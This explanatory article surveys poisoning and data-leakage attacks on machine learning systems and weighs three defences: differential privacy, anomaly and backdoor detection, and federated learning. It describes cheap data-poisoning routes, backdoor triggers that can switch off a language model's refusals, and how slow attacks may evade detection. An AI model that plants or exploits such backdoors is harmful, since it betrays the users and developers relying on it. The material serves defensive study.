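# Noise injection, pattern detection and federated learning as defences for AI systems, and what they cost

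## Poisoning, leakage and the three defences

Machine learning systems learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules that a programmer writes, which exposes them to two kinds of attack. In poisoning, an attacker tampers with the training data, or with contributions to training, so that the model learns something the attacker wants. In leakage, the model, its outputs or the messages that computers exchange during training reveal the training data. Government security agencies recommend three defences specific to these systems: adding calibrated random noise during training, detecting data or behaviour that looks statistically unusual, and training across many data holders without pooling their data.

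### How training works, and where an attacker can reach it

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which the UK government commissioned, describes training as exposing the model to labelled data and adjusting its parameters to minimise errors. The adjustment relies on the gradient, a list with one number per parameter. Each number shows how the error on some data would change if its parameter moved, and so which way to move it.

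Suppose a hospital uses a patient's number of earlier admissions to predict how many days they will stay, with the formula stay = w × admissions + b. Training starts from a guess, say w = 2 and b = 0. One patient had 3 earlier admissions and stayed 9 days, but the formula predicts 6. The squared error is (6 − 9)² = 9, and its slope is 2 × (6 − 9) × 3 = −18 for w and 2 × (6 − 9) = −6 for b. The training program moves each parameter a small step against its slope. With a step size of 0.01, w becomes 2.18 and b becomes 0.06, and the prediction rises to 6.6. Real training averages these slopes, called gradients, over a batch of records before each step and repeats the step many times. A large language model has billions of parameters and predicts the next piece of text, but it is trained the same way.

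This arithmetic shows how poisoning and leakage can happen. If an attacker adds a false record of a patient with 3 admissions who stayed 90 days, the record's slopes are −504 and −168, so it changes the parameters 28 times as much as the honest record does. Anyone who sees the honest record's two slopes can divide −18 by −6 to get the patient's 3 admissions. If they also know the current values of w and b, they can work out the 9-day stay.

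An attacker can target an AI system during data collection, during training, or once the finished model is in use. The cheapest known attacks target data collection, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and five partner agencies describe two of them. Some large image datasets are lists of web addresses, and some of those addresses lapse, so anyone who buys an expired domain can change what later downloaders of the dataset receive. Buying enough domains to poison a dataset effectively often costs about $1,000, and can cost as little as $60 for one dataset, COYO-700M. The second attack exploits the snapshots of its text that Wikipedia publishes twice a month at known times. An attacker who edits pages just beforehand can get false text into the snapshot before other editors remove it, and the agencies cite an estimate that up to 6.5% of Wikipedia could be poisoned this way.

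An attacker needs more access during training than against a finished model, where sending queries and reading the answers can be enough. To interfere with training, the attacker needs some control over the code, the parameters, or one of the computers that contribute to a shared model.

### The kinds of poisoning

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) classify poisoning attacks by the attacker's goal in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks and countermeasures from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

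Some attackers want indiscriminate damage. In an early case from 2008, Nelson and colleagues trained a spam filter on spam they had filled with words common in legitimate mail, and the filter began to block legitimate mail. This kind of damage is the easiest to notice because it shows up in ordinary accuracy figures.

Targeted poisoning is meant to cause errors on a few chosen inputs and can leave average performance almost unchanged. In one documented incident that nearly fits this description, attackers submitted near-copies of a ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that classifies suspicious files, to get that one family misclassified.

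A backdoor is a poisoned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, the trigger. Gu and colleagues built the first one in 2017 by adding a small patch to some training images and relabelling them. The classifier then put any image with the patch into the attacker's chosen class. Wenger and colleagues later used sunglasses and earrings as triggers against face recognition. In a language model, the trigger can be a phrase that switches off the model's refusals. The attacker has to plant the trigger and later present it, and an ordinary accuracy test in between may find nothing wrong.

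There is less agreement on how worried to be about poisoning than on the definitions. Vassilev and colleagues judge it difficult to mount in the real world, because the attacker must control part of the training process. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners call the two web-based methods reasonably straightforward. Both judgements can hold, because the difficulty depends on where the data comes from. A bank that trains on its own vetted records gives an outsider few chances to tamper with them, while a developer who scrapes the web accepts text and images from anyone. The three real incidents in the NIST taxonomy (the VirusTotal case, Microsoft's Tay chatbot in 2016 and mass mailings meant to retrain Gmail's spam filter) all involved systems that kept learning from whatever outsiders sent them. The $60 and 6.5% figures, by contrast, come from researchers who worked out what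 an attacker could do.

### The kinds of leakage

Membership inference means working out whether a given record was in the training data. That alone can be harmful. If a model was trained on patients with a rare disease, showing that someone's record was in the training data reveals their diagnosis. Vassilev and colleagues credit a simple version of the attack to Yeom and colleagues. Training lowers the model's error on the training records, so the attacker measures its error on the record in question and guesses that the record was in the training data if the error is below the average for training examples.

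Extraction recovers the training text itself. Carlini and colleagues planted artificial, easily recognised strings in a language model's training data, then recovered them from the model. Later work extracted real training text from GPT-2 by feeding it different openings and testing which continuations came from the training set. Other researchers recovered fragments of *New York Times* articles by supplying a single sentence for the model to continue. Larger models are more likely to reproduce training text exactly, and an attacker who already knows part of a text can extract more of it.

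An attacker can reconstruct training data from the messages sent during training, without a finished model. When several organisations train a model together, each sends the others, or a central server, an update, which is the gradient or parameter change computed on its own data. NIST describes two such attacks in a blog series with the UK government. Hitaj and colleagues trained a second model to recreate images of handwritten digits from these updates, and Zhu and colleagues recovered near-perfect copies of training data from the updates of four different models. Recovering data from updates is like dividing −18 by −6, but with far more unknowns.

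Data can leak during training or from the finished model, and each kind of leak needs different protection. Input privacy means that nobody learns anything about what the participants feed into training, in particular their individual updates. Output privacy means that nobody learns anything about the training data from the finished model. A system can have one without the other, since a model may memorise a patient's record even if every update was kept private, and the server may see every update even if the finished model reveals nothing. *Protecting Trained Models in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024), a post by the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit in the same UK–US series, therefore says that a complete system combines techniques for both.

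### The three defences

Noise is the defence for output privacy, and it began in official statistics. Dinur and Nissim showed that an attacker could rebuild individual records from published aggregate figures. This led to differential privacy, which guarantees that adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any outcome by at most a stated amount. Models are usually trained under this guarantee with DP-SGD, which limits the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise to the sum at every step. In the hospital example, the limit would cap the pull of the false record, which is otherwise 28 times that of the honest one, although DP-SGD was designed to prevent leakage, not poisoning.

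Pattern detection was originally aimed at poisoning, and it provides neither kind of privacy. It relies on the premise that poisoned examples usually differ measurably from honest ones, so a program can find and remove them before training. Cretu and colleagues trained many models on different slices of network traffic data and had them vote on what looked abnormal. Nelson and colleagues dropped any example that lowered a spam filter's accuracy when added to the training data. Operators can also apply the idea to models already in use by watching for unusual queries. According to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns*, a 2026 advisory tells US developers to monitor for anomalous accounts and query volumes, though the concern is that rivals will copy the model's abilities, not that training data will be exposed.

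Federated learning avoids the risk of gathering sensitive records in one place. The data holders, or clients, keep their records, compute updates locally and send only those updates to a server, which combines them into a shared model. A group of banks could train a fraud detector this way without sharing transactions with one another. Federated learning does not fully provide input privacy, since the updates can reveal information about the records, and NIST says that it is not a complete solution on its own. Designers therefore add cryptography such as secure aggregation, which lets the server learn the sum of the updates without seeing any individual update.

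### Who recommends them

On 23 May 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI, and the national cyber security centres of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance on securing the data used in AI systems. The guidance is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily operations, including defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. Most of its ten general practices are ordinary data security: tracking where data came from, checking cryptographic hashes, signing revisions, encrypting data, controlling access and deleting data securely.

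The eighth practice, on privacy-preserving techniques, covers both differential privacy and federated learning. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that computational demands may limit the use of all such techniques in practice. For differential privacy alone, they also acknowledge a tradeoff between protection against membership inference and accuracy on the task. They describe adding noise to the data, whereas DP-SGD adds it to the gradients, so a reader who followed the guidance literally would build something different. For federated learning, they recommend adding secure multi-party computation, a family of cryptographic methods that let parties compute jointly on their data without revealing it to each other.

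The agencies discuss anomaly detection later in the document, among the remedies for maliciously modified data, and mention no drawbacks. That is surprising, since a filter that removes suspicious data will also remove some good data, and people have to decide how to handle its alerts. The agencies do acknowledge the problem of scale, describing filtering as a best-effort endeavour for the enormous datasets behind general-purpose models and finding it impractical, for now, to prescribe precise methods.

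The NIST taxonomy, published two months earlier, is more cautious about countermeasures in general. Vassilev and colleagues contrast machine learning with cryptography, where designers can often prove a scheme secure under stated conditions. No such proofs exist for common learning algorithms, and developers adopt many defences because they appear to work. They say a typical defence looks powerful when published but soon fails against an attack its inventors had not tried, so they want inventors to attack their own proposals first. Differential privacy is the main exception, because its guarantee limits membership inference and reconstruction whatever method the attacker uses. It does not prevent model copying, however, and several attempts to use it to hide facts about whole groups in the training data have failed.

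### Where the advocates disagree

Researchers disagree about whether noise added for privacy also stops poisoning. Ma and colleagues argue that it does by definition, because if no single record can change the outcome much, neither can a single poisoned one. Vassilev and colleagues accept that noise and gradient limits help to some extent against malicious updates, but they regard the protection as incomplete and the loss of accuracy as a real drawback. How well the noise protects depends largely on how many records the attacker controls.

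Detection raises a different worry, that an attacker who knows about it may be able to evade it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners suggest telling an attack from natural data drift by its speed, with abrupt change pointing to an attacker, but an attacker who has read the guidance can go slowly. Khaddaj and colleagues also show that, without further assumptions about the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a naturally occurring feature in the data. Proponents of detection reply that there are workable assumptions, such as that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the dataset.

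People disagree about how much a federated learning update reveals under realistic conditions, with large batches and large models, and about whether the design makes poisoning easier by admitting contributors whose data nobody can inspect. The poisoning risk makes it hard to use all three defences at once, because detecting a malicious update requires inspecting it, which secure aggregation is designed to prevent. Noise adds another complication because someone has to add it. In a scheme by Kairouz and colleagues that the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit describes, each participant adds a little noise, which protects the finished model even from a dishonest server, provided the participants do their part.

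The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit reports that simple models such as logistic regression and decision trees often stay accurate under differential privacy, while larger neural networks need more noise and can lose considerable accuracy. It also cites Li and colleagues, who fine-tuned language models already trained on public text with differential privacy and came close to the accuracy of ordinary training. It is debatable whether this solves the problem or trades lost accuracy for lost privacy, since the public text gets no protection.

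## The case for noise: limiting what any one record can do

Researchers in differential privacy think a defence should come with a proof, not just a list of attacks it has survived. The proof has to cover every way of studying the finished model, including methods nobody has invented yet, and hold whatever the attacker already knows.

### The definition

In 2006, Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, considered a trusted server that answers questions about a private database and adds random noise to each answer. They compared two databases that differ in a single entry, and required that every possible series of answers be about as likely with one as with the other:

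|ln( Pr[answers from database 1] / Pr[answers from database 2] )| ≤ ε

The number ε (epsilon) limits how far apart the two probabilities can be, so that neither is more than e^ε times the other. With ε = 0.1, answers that have a 10% chance under one database have a chance of between about 9% and 11% under the other. With ε = 2 the factor is 7.4, and with ε = 8 it is nearly 3,000.

The condition must hold for every attacker, including one who knows every other entry in the database. It does not stop anyone from learning facts about people in general. If the database shows that smoking is linked to heart disease, an insurer can raise its estimate of a known smoker's risk. Dwork and colleagues do not count that as a breach, because the insurer would have learned the same thing without that smoker's entry.

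The amount of noise depends on the sensitivity of the question, which is the most that one entry can change the true answer. Suppose a researcher asks a hospital how many of its patients have diabetes. One patient's entry changes the count by at most 1, so the sensitivity is 1. The server draws noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides, with a scale equal to the sensitivity divided by ε. For ε = 0.5 the scale is 2, and the noise moves the count up or down by 2 on average. The same noise is enough for a hundred patients or a million, so the relative error shrinks as the database grows. The epsilons of successive answers add up, so each answer uses more of the privacy budget.

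Epsilon (ε) cannot be as small as the failure probabilities that cryptographers demand. Changing n entries one at a time can turn a database of n entries into a completely different one. If ε is far below 1/n, each change affects the answers so little that all n changes together hardly affect them, and the answers carry no useful information about the data. A useful system therefore has to leak something, and Dwork and colleagues treat the size of ε as a policy choice.

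Developers who train models use a slightly looser definition. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, write it as:

Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ

Here M is the training program, d and d′ are two training sets that differ by the presence of one record, and S is any set of models that the program might produce. The new term δ (delta) lets the plain guarantee fail with a small probability, preferably below 1/n, where n is the number of records. The 2006 paper shows why δ has to be that small with the example of a program that picks one record at random and publishes it in full. This program exposes somebody every time, but any particular record has only a 1/n chance of exposure, so the program satisfies the looser definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n.

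The formula also does not define what counts as one record, a choice called the privacy unit. Abadi and colleagues used one labelled image. For a language model, the unit can be one text sequence or everything that one person contributed. Protection weakens when a person has several records, because the inequality must be applied once for each. Someone with 10 records, each protected at ε = 1, has a combined guarantee of only ε = 10, with a larger δ.

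### What the guarantee means to an attacker

Two rates describe how well membership inference works. The true positive rate is the share of training records that the attacker correctly flags, and the false positive rate is the share of other records that the attacker flags by mistake. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) describes differential privacy as a requirement that any membership inference test either flag many other records by mistake or miss many training records.

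The limit follows directly from the definition. Let S be all the models that would lead the attacker to answer "yes, this record was in the data". The probability of S is the true positive rate if the record was there and the false positive rate if it was not, so:

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

In *That which we call private* (2019), Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues credit this bound to Hall and colleagues. Its value depends on how many false alarms the attacker will accept. According to *Gaussian Membership Inference Privacy* (2023), attackers ideally want a false-alarm rate as low as 0.1%, to be confident about the records they name.

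At a false positive rate of 1% and ε = 2, the attacker can correctly identify at most 7.4% of the training records, plus a negligible δ. At ε = 8 the formula gives 2,981%, which sets no limit. The definition also applies to the attacker's "no" answers, which gives a second limit, but when the first exceeds 100%, the second is only slightly below 100%. The table shows the lower of the two limits, leaving out δ.

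| ε | Highest true positive rate at 1% false positives | Highest true positive rate at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.74% |
| 3 | 20.1% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 14.8% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

These figures somewhat understate the protection from training with Gaussian noise, because a single pair of ε and δ describes it only roughly. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, prefer a measure called μ. Under this measure, detecting a record must be at least as hard as telling whether one random number came from a bell curve centred on 0 or from one centred on μ. If a training run fits this description exactly, ε = 8 with δ = 10⁻⁵ corresponds to a μ of about 1.7. An attacker can then identify at most about 25% of training records at a 1% false positive rate, which is still about 25 times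 what random guessing would achieve.

The value of δ matters most when an attacker rarely guesses that a record was in the training data. Even at a false positive rate of zero, the bound allows a true positive rate of δ, so an attacker could make positive guesses only in the rare runs where the guarantee fails and be right every time. *Bounding Membership Inference* (2022) proves that when δ is above zero, nothing limits the accuracy of positive guesses unless the attacker makes them with some minimum probability.

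### How DP-SGD works

DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent, changes the ordinary training step so that no record can have more than a fixed influence on it. In the version by Abadi and colleagues, each step runs as follows:

1. The program picks a random batch, and every record has the same small chance of joining it.
2. It computes the gradient of each record separately. If the gradient's length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, exceeds a limit C, the program scales it down to length C. This is clipping, and it leaves the gradient's direction unchanged.
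3. It adds up the clipped gradients.
4. It adds Gaussian noise to every entry of the sum. The noise has a standard deviation of σ × C, where σ is a number that the developer chooses.
5. It divides by the expected batch size and moves the parameters a small step against the result.
6. It adds the privacy cost of the step to a running account.

The hospital formula from the previous section, stay = w × admissions + b, is small enough to work through by hand. This example again starts from w = 2 and b = 0, and uses a batch of four records that includes the false 90-day stay. C is 5 and σ is 1.

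| Record | Gradient for (w, b) | Length | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 admissions, 9 days | (−18, −6) | 19.0 | (−4.74, −1.58) |
| 1 admission, 3 days | (−2, −2) | 2.8 | (−2, −2) |
| 2 admissions, 3 days | (4, 2) | 4.5 | (4, 2) |
| 3 admissions, 90 days (false) | (−504, −168) | 531.3 | (−4.74, −1.58) |

The clipped gradients add up to (−7.49, −3.16). Without clipping, the sum would be (−520, −174), nearly all of it from the false record. Suppose the two noise values, drawn with a standard deviation of 5, are 3.1 and −4.4. The noisy sum is then (−4.39, −7.56), and dividing by four gives (−1.10, −1.89). With a step size of 0.01, w rises to 2.011 and b to 0.019.

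The noise has more than doubled the step for b, which shows how badly DP-SGD works on tiny batches. In a batch of 4,000, the program would divide the same noise by 4,000, so the noise would barely change the step. Clipping ensures that adding or removing any record moves the sum by at most 5, and the noise is about as large, so nobody who sees the noisy sum can be sure whether the record was there.

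Training repeats this step thousands of times, and each repetition reveals a little more. Adding up the epsilons of all the steps is the crudest way to account for this, and it greatly overstates the total. Abadi and colleagues instead treated the privacy loss of a step as a random quantity, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities that the definition compares. An unlucky noise draw makes the loss large, but thousands of draws are very unlikely all to be unlucky, so the total ε grows with the square root of the number of steps. Their moments accountant tracks statistics about this loss that add up from step to step, then converts the totals into an ε and δ. For 10,000 steps, with 1% of the data in each batch, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, it gives ε ≈ 1.26, compared with 9.34 from the best earlier method.

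An epsilon is therefore a proven upper limit, and a better proof can lower it without changing the model. In experiments by Erlingsson and colleagues, one model had an ε of 8,421 by simple addition and 10 by Rényi accounting, a close relative of the moments accountant. Jayaraman and Evans trained models to the same ε under several accounting methods and found that the models with the newer methods leaked more. Erlingsson and colleagues explain that those models had less protection because tighter accounting lets a developer reach a given ε with less noise.

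The proof also holds only for a program that follows the algorithm. The analysis by Abadi and colleagues assumes that each record joins each batch independently. For efficiency, they instead shuffled the records and split them into batches, so their epsilons strictly apply to a slightly different program from the one they ran.

### Where to put the noise

Developers could add noise to the data before training, as the joint guidance of the six security agencies describes. People who add noise to their own records are protected even from whoever collects the data, but this method requires much more noise overall. For a diabetes count over 10,000 patients, adding noise separately to every record produces an error about 100 times as large as adding a single draw of the same size to the total, because the combined error from independent draws grows with the square root of their number. Dwork and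 colleagues also proved that no sanitised copy of a database can be useful for every simple counting question, unless the number of entries is exponential in the length of each entry. Whoever adds the noise therefore has to know in advance what the copy is for.

Another option is to train normally and add noise to the finished parameters. But nobody has a tight general bound on a neural network's sensitivity, meaning how far one record can move its final parameters, and Abadi and colleagues expect that noise sized for the worst case would ruin the model.

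Adding noise to the model's answers is closest to what the original server did, but each answer uses up some of the privacy budget. A public chatbot that answers millions of questions would soon exhaust any reasonable budget. When a server answers unlimited questions about subsets of its records with too little noise, Dinur and Nissim's reconstruction attack gets only about 0.01% of the entries wrong.

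Adding noise to the gradients avoids both difficulties, because clipping fixes the sensitivity in advance and privacy loss stops accumulating when training ends. The guarantee covers the model's parameters and therefore anything later computed from them, including any number of answers. Abadi and colleagues had in mind models on mobile phones, whose owners can inspect the parameters directly. Their guarantee holds even if the attacker controls all the training data except the one record being protected.

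Noise without clipping does not provide such a guarantee. In the hospital batch, the false record contributes −504 to the first entry of the unclipped sum, and noise with a standard deviation of 5 is far too small to hide it. A false stay of 900 days would contribute about ten times as much, so no fixed amount of noise would hide every possible record.

Clipping without noise also fails, because removing the false record changes the clipped sum from (−7.49, −3.16) to exactly (−2.74, −1.58), and anyone who knows the other three records can tell from the sum whether the false one was included. A developer who clips and adds noise but does not track the privacy loss may have protected the data well, but cannot say whether ε is 1 or 10,000.

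### Testing guarantees with planted records

An audit measures leakage by attacking a model whose training data the auditor controls. The auditor plants records called canaries in the data, holds back similar records for comparison, and checks whether an attack can tell the two groups apart. The bound on membership inference limits the ratio of true positive rate to false positive rate to about e^ε, so the attack's results give a lower bound on ε. If an attack catches 20% of the canaries at a 1% false positive rate, e^ε must be at least about 20, so ε is at least about 3. If this lower bound exceeds the upper bound from the privacy proof by more than sampling error, either the proof or the code is wrong.

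Early experiments with planted strings by Carlini and colleagues supported using noise as a defence. In their NIST post on protecting trained models, Near and Darais report that training with differential privacy stopped the attack, which could otherwise extract data such as social security numbers. Newer audits examine fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on new and often sensitive data.

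Details such as a phone number may appear many times in a company's emails, and repetition makes memorisation more likely. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) measured how much in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*. They planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each appearing 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 times, among 75,000 training examples. They then fine-tuned each of four models, with one to two billion parameters, in three ways: normally, with clipping alone, and with DP-SGD at ε = 5 and δ = 10⁻⁵. To test whether an address or number could be extracted, they gave the model the text leading up to it and asked the model to complete it. The table gives the share they extracted, averaged over three training runs.

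| Model | Normal, 10 repeats | Normal, 50 repeats | Clipping only, 10 repeats | Clipping only, 50 repeats | DP-SGD, 50 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 64.4% | 100% | 2.2% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 88.1% | 100% | 40.8% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 1.1% | 61.7% | 0.3% | 83.3% | 0% |
| VaultGemma-1B | 0% | 45.8% | 0% | 45.0% | 0% |

Clipping alone delayed extraction in two of the models but did not prevent it, and at 50 repeats it made Gemma-3 leak more. With both clipping and noise, all 9,600 extraction attempts failed, and the attack still failed when the attacker drew ten random completions for each value. Under normal training, repetition caused the leakage. When Noor and colleagues retrained Gemma-2 with the same 50 values at each frequency, the share they extracted rose from 0% at one copy to 36% at five and 98% at 50.

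The VaultGemma row shows how narrow a guarantee can be. Its developers trained the model under differential privacy from the start, with one text sequence as the privacy unit. The guarantee covers only the original training text, so it did not protect the phone numbers that Noor and colleagues added later.

The zeros for DP-SGD are encouraging, but the guarantee does not explain them. An ε of 5 protects one training example. For a phone number that appears in 50 examples, the simple calculation gives ε = 250, which is too large to give any useful limit. The noisy models also ended up less accurate than the others after the same number of training passes, so they may have leaked less partly because they had learned less overall. Each model had only 80 values at the highest frequency, too few to reveal a leak that affects one person in several hundred. Noor and colleagues warn that observing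 no extraction does not show it is impossible.

The experiments also showed that membership inference and extraction can give quite different results. In a broader set of runs, one membership test separated training records from others almost perfectly on several normally trained models. But across the main experiments, the same test did little better than chance at predicting which planted values the attacker would extract. An auditor who runs only one kind of attack may therefore misjudge the risk from the other.

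The choice of canaries matters just as much. Mitchell and colleagues, at Google Research, fine-tuned models on emails from the energy company Enron that US regulators had made public. For each type of canary, they planted 3,000 examples and held back another 3,000. Earlier auditors had used strings of random tokens, real emails or templates filled with invented personal details. Mitchell and colleagues instead had a language model write plausible Enron emails with its randomness turned up, which made the text unusual but still easy for the fine-tuned model to learn.

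They then tried DP-SGD with very little noise, a σ of about 0.004, and trained for longer so that the model predicted unseen emails as well as an ordinary model did. The proven μ was about 13,000, or roughly 570 under more realistic assumptions, and both figures are too large to give a useful guarantee. Every older type of canary still stayed below the level that Mitchell and colleagues consider worrying, at which an attacker catches 75% of canaries with 25% false positives. Only the new canaries exceeded it, although each had appeared in the data just once, so an auditor using the older types would have passed the model.

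### Why large epsilons often resist known attacks

Attacks on models with large epsilons usually succeed much less often than the bound allows. Noor and colleagues repeated their audit at ε = 3, 5 and 8 and got almost indistinguishable results, though the bound permits far more leakage at 8 than at 3. Erlingsson and colleagues attacked a simple classifier with a proven ε of 100 and identified 8.9% of its training records at a 5% false positive rate. They calculated from this that its true ε was at least 0.05. Applying the membership bound directly to the two rates raises that minimum to about 0.6, still far below 100.

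Part of the gap arises because the proofs assume the worst case, in which the record is as exposed as possible and the attacker knows all the other records and sees the noisy result of every training step. Most real records are less unusual, and most real attackers see only the finished model. Accounting methods also overestimate ε, as the fall from 8,421 to 10 for a single model shows. A large ε therefore overstates the danger to some extent.

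The rest of the gap comes from weak attacks. Erlingsson and colleagues called their own attacks fairly simplistic, and the Enron audit shows how much a better canary can reveal. An auditor who finds no leakage cannot tell how much of the gap comes from a cautious proof and how much from a weak attack. For this reason, Mitchell and colleagues call a clean audit necessary but often insufficient, and advise developers handling sensitive data to also use formal methods such as DP-SGD.

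The difference matters most once a developer has published a model's parameters, because anyone can then keep a copy and try attacks that did not exist at the time of the audit. A proof with a small ε limits those attacks too, whereas a clean audit of a model with a large ε shows only that the model withstood the attacks the auditors tried.

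## The case for detection: finding bad data and suspicious use

Supporters of detection would rather find and remove attacks than limit the influence of every record. They argue that attacks leave statistical traces. A backdoor works only if the model responds strongly to the trigger, and a program can measure that response. Copying a model through its answers takes a great many queries, which the operator can count. Once the developer has deleted the bad data or blocked the account, training and use continue as before, without clipping or noise.

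Which method a defender can use depends on what the defender has access to.

| Method | What the defender needs | What it can find |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier filtering | The training data, and ideally some trusted data for comparison | Poisoned examples with unusual values |
| Spectral signatures, activation clustering | Labelled training data and a model trained on it | Examples that plant a backdoor |
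| Trigger search | The finished model's files, but not its training data | A backdoor already in the model |
| Input checks | The model in use, and its predictions or internal activity | A single input that contains a trigger |
| Query monitoring | Records of who sent which queries | Extraction of training data, copying of the model |

### Outlier filtering

The simplest filter drops examples with unusual values. Suppose a hospital's genuine patient stays average 6 days, with a standard deviation of 3, and the filter drops any stay more than three standard deviations above the average. The cutoff is 15 days, so the filter removes the false 90-day stay from the earlier example. A false stay of 14 days gets through, but it does much less damage.

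That cutoff came from honest data. If the developer has only the tampered data, the false records help set the cutoff. With one false 90-day stay among 100 records, the cutoff rises to about 33 days and the filter still works. With ten, the average rises to 14.4 days and the standard deviation to about 25, which puts the cutoff at 90.5 days, so the filter keeps all ten.

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018), Chen, Carvalho and colleagues say that an outlier defence published a year earlier by Steinhardt and colleagues loses much of its effect without a clean dataset to learn from. They also explain that Nelson's spam-filter defence, which drops examples that lower accuracy, cannot find backdoors because a backdoor does not lower accuracy on ordinary data. They add that the defence is impractical for a neural network because it requires retraining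 the model about as many times as there are examples.

Altered images are also hard to detect from the raw data. Photographs of birds, for example, differ so much in colour and background that a few altered pixels do not make one an outlier. Two methods from 2018 therefore examine the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of a neural network produces as it processes an input. The later layers respond to whatever best predicts the label. In a poisoned dataset the trigger predicts the label very well, so training amplifies the trigger's signal.

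### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, assume an attacker who supplies some of the training images and their labels, while the developer does the training. Their method has seven steps:

1. Train a model on all the data, including any poisoned examples.
2. Take all the examples with one label and record their activations in a late layer.
3. Subtract the average, so that the points are centred on zero.
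4. Find the direction along which the centred points vary most.
5. Score each example by its squared distance from the average along that direction.
6. Remove the highest scorers, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned examples expected.
7. Repeat for every label, then train a new model from scratch on what remains.

In a simplified example, the layer has only two activations, and eight images are labelled "bird". Six show birds, and the other two show aeroplanes to which the attacker has added a small patch. Each image's two activations give a point, and the average of all eight points is (4, 3).

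| Image | Activations | After centring | Distance from average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird 1 | (2, 10) | (−2, 7) | 7.3 | 4 |
| Bird 2 | (3, 2) | (−1, −1) | 1.4 | 1 |
| Bird 3 | (1, 2) | (−3, −1) | 3.2 | 9 |
| Bird 4 | (2, 2) | (−2, −1) | 2.2 | 4 |
| Bird 5 | (3, 1) | (−1, −2) | 2.2 | 1 |
| Bird 6 | (1, 1) | (−3, −2) | 3.6 | 9 |
| Aeroplane 1 | (10, 4) | (6, 1) | 6.1 | 36 |
| Aeroplane 2 | (10, 2) | (6, −1) | 6.1 | 36 |

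The squares of the centred first activations add up to 100, and those of the second add up to 62. The products of the two centred activations add up to zero, so no diagonal direction has more variance than the first axis. The first axis is therefore the direction of greatest variance, and the score is the square of the first centred activation.

An ordinary outlier filter would drop Bird 1 first, because it lies furthest from the average. But Bird 1 is a single odd photograph, while the two aeroplanes share a patch that displaces them in the same direction. Together the aeroplanes account for most of the variance along the first axis, so they get by far the highest scores. If the developer expects at most two poisoned images, the program removes three: both aeroplanes and one of the two birds that score 9.

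The method works when the poisoned examples lie far enough from the honest ones. Let p be the poisoned share of the examples with one label, and let σ² be an upper limit on the variance within each group in any direction. Tran and colleagues prove that the top direction separates the two groups, apart from a small share of each, if:

squared distance between the two group averages ≥ 6σ² / p

At p = 10% the averages must be about 7.7σ apart, and at p = 1% about 24σ. Poisoned examples are therefore harder to separate when there are fewer of them, although they may also fail to plant the backdoor. The constant 6 is somewhat arbitrary, but the trend does not depend on it.

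Tran and colleagues tested the filter on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs with 5,000 for each of ten labels. Adding 250 poisoned images to one label often made the model misclassify around 90% or more of test images with the trigger. After filtering and retraining, that rate fell in all the main experiments to within one percentage point of the rate for a model trained on clean data. In the worst case, 57 of the 250 poisoned images survived the filter, but the attack's success rate still fell from 74% to 2%. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 92% and 93%. The filter also worked when cats and dogs were merged into one varied class called "pets", but it failed when applied to raw pixels.

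The filter also removes many clean images. The defender doesn't know which label the attacker chose, so with a limit of 250 poisoned images, the filter removes 375 images from each of the ten labels, 3,750 in all, to catch at most 250 poisoned ones. This loss matters little for CIFAR-10, which has plenty of similar photographs. It matters more for a hospital with few records of a rare disease, because its rarest cases may score highest and be removed.

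Researchers still build on the method. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models that process computer code. Every attack tested on these models succeeded 100% of the time, even with 1% of the data poisoned.

### Activation clustering

Chen and colleagues observe that a poisoned model gives the same label to two kinds of input for different reasons. For example, it labels one image as a speed limit sign because it detects the features of a speed limit sign, and another because it detects a stop sign with a sticker on it. The model's activations for inputs with that label should therefore form two groups.

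The program trains a model on the untrusted data, records the activations of the last hidden layer, and groups them by label. It compresses each list of activations to ten numbers, because distances between very long lists are less informative. It then treats each compressed list as a point and divides the points for each label into two clusters with k-means, which assigns every point to the nearer of two centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes.

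K-means always produces two clusters, even from clean data, so the developer still has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. Chen and colleagues tried three tests:

- **Size.** Clean classes usually split fairly evenly, and at worst 70 to 30. If an attacker can have poisoned at most 15% of a class, a cluster of that size or less is suspicious.
- **Fit.** A silhouette score measures how well two clusters describe the points. Clean classes scored at most 0.11 and most poisoned ones at least 0.15, but two poisoned classes scored only 0.10 and 0.09.
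- **Retraining.** The developer trains a new model without the suspicious cluster and asks it to classify that cluster. Honest examples mostly get their original label back, while poisoned ones mostly get the label of whatever they really show.

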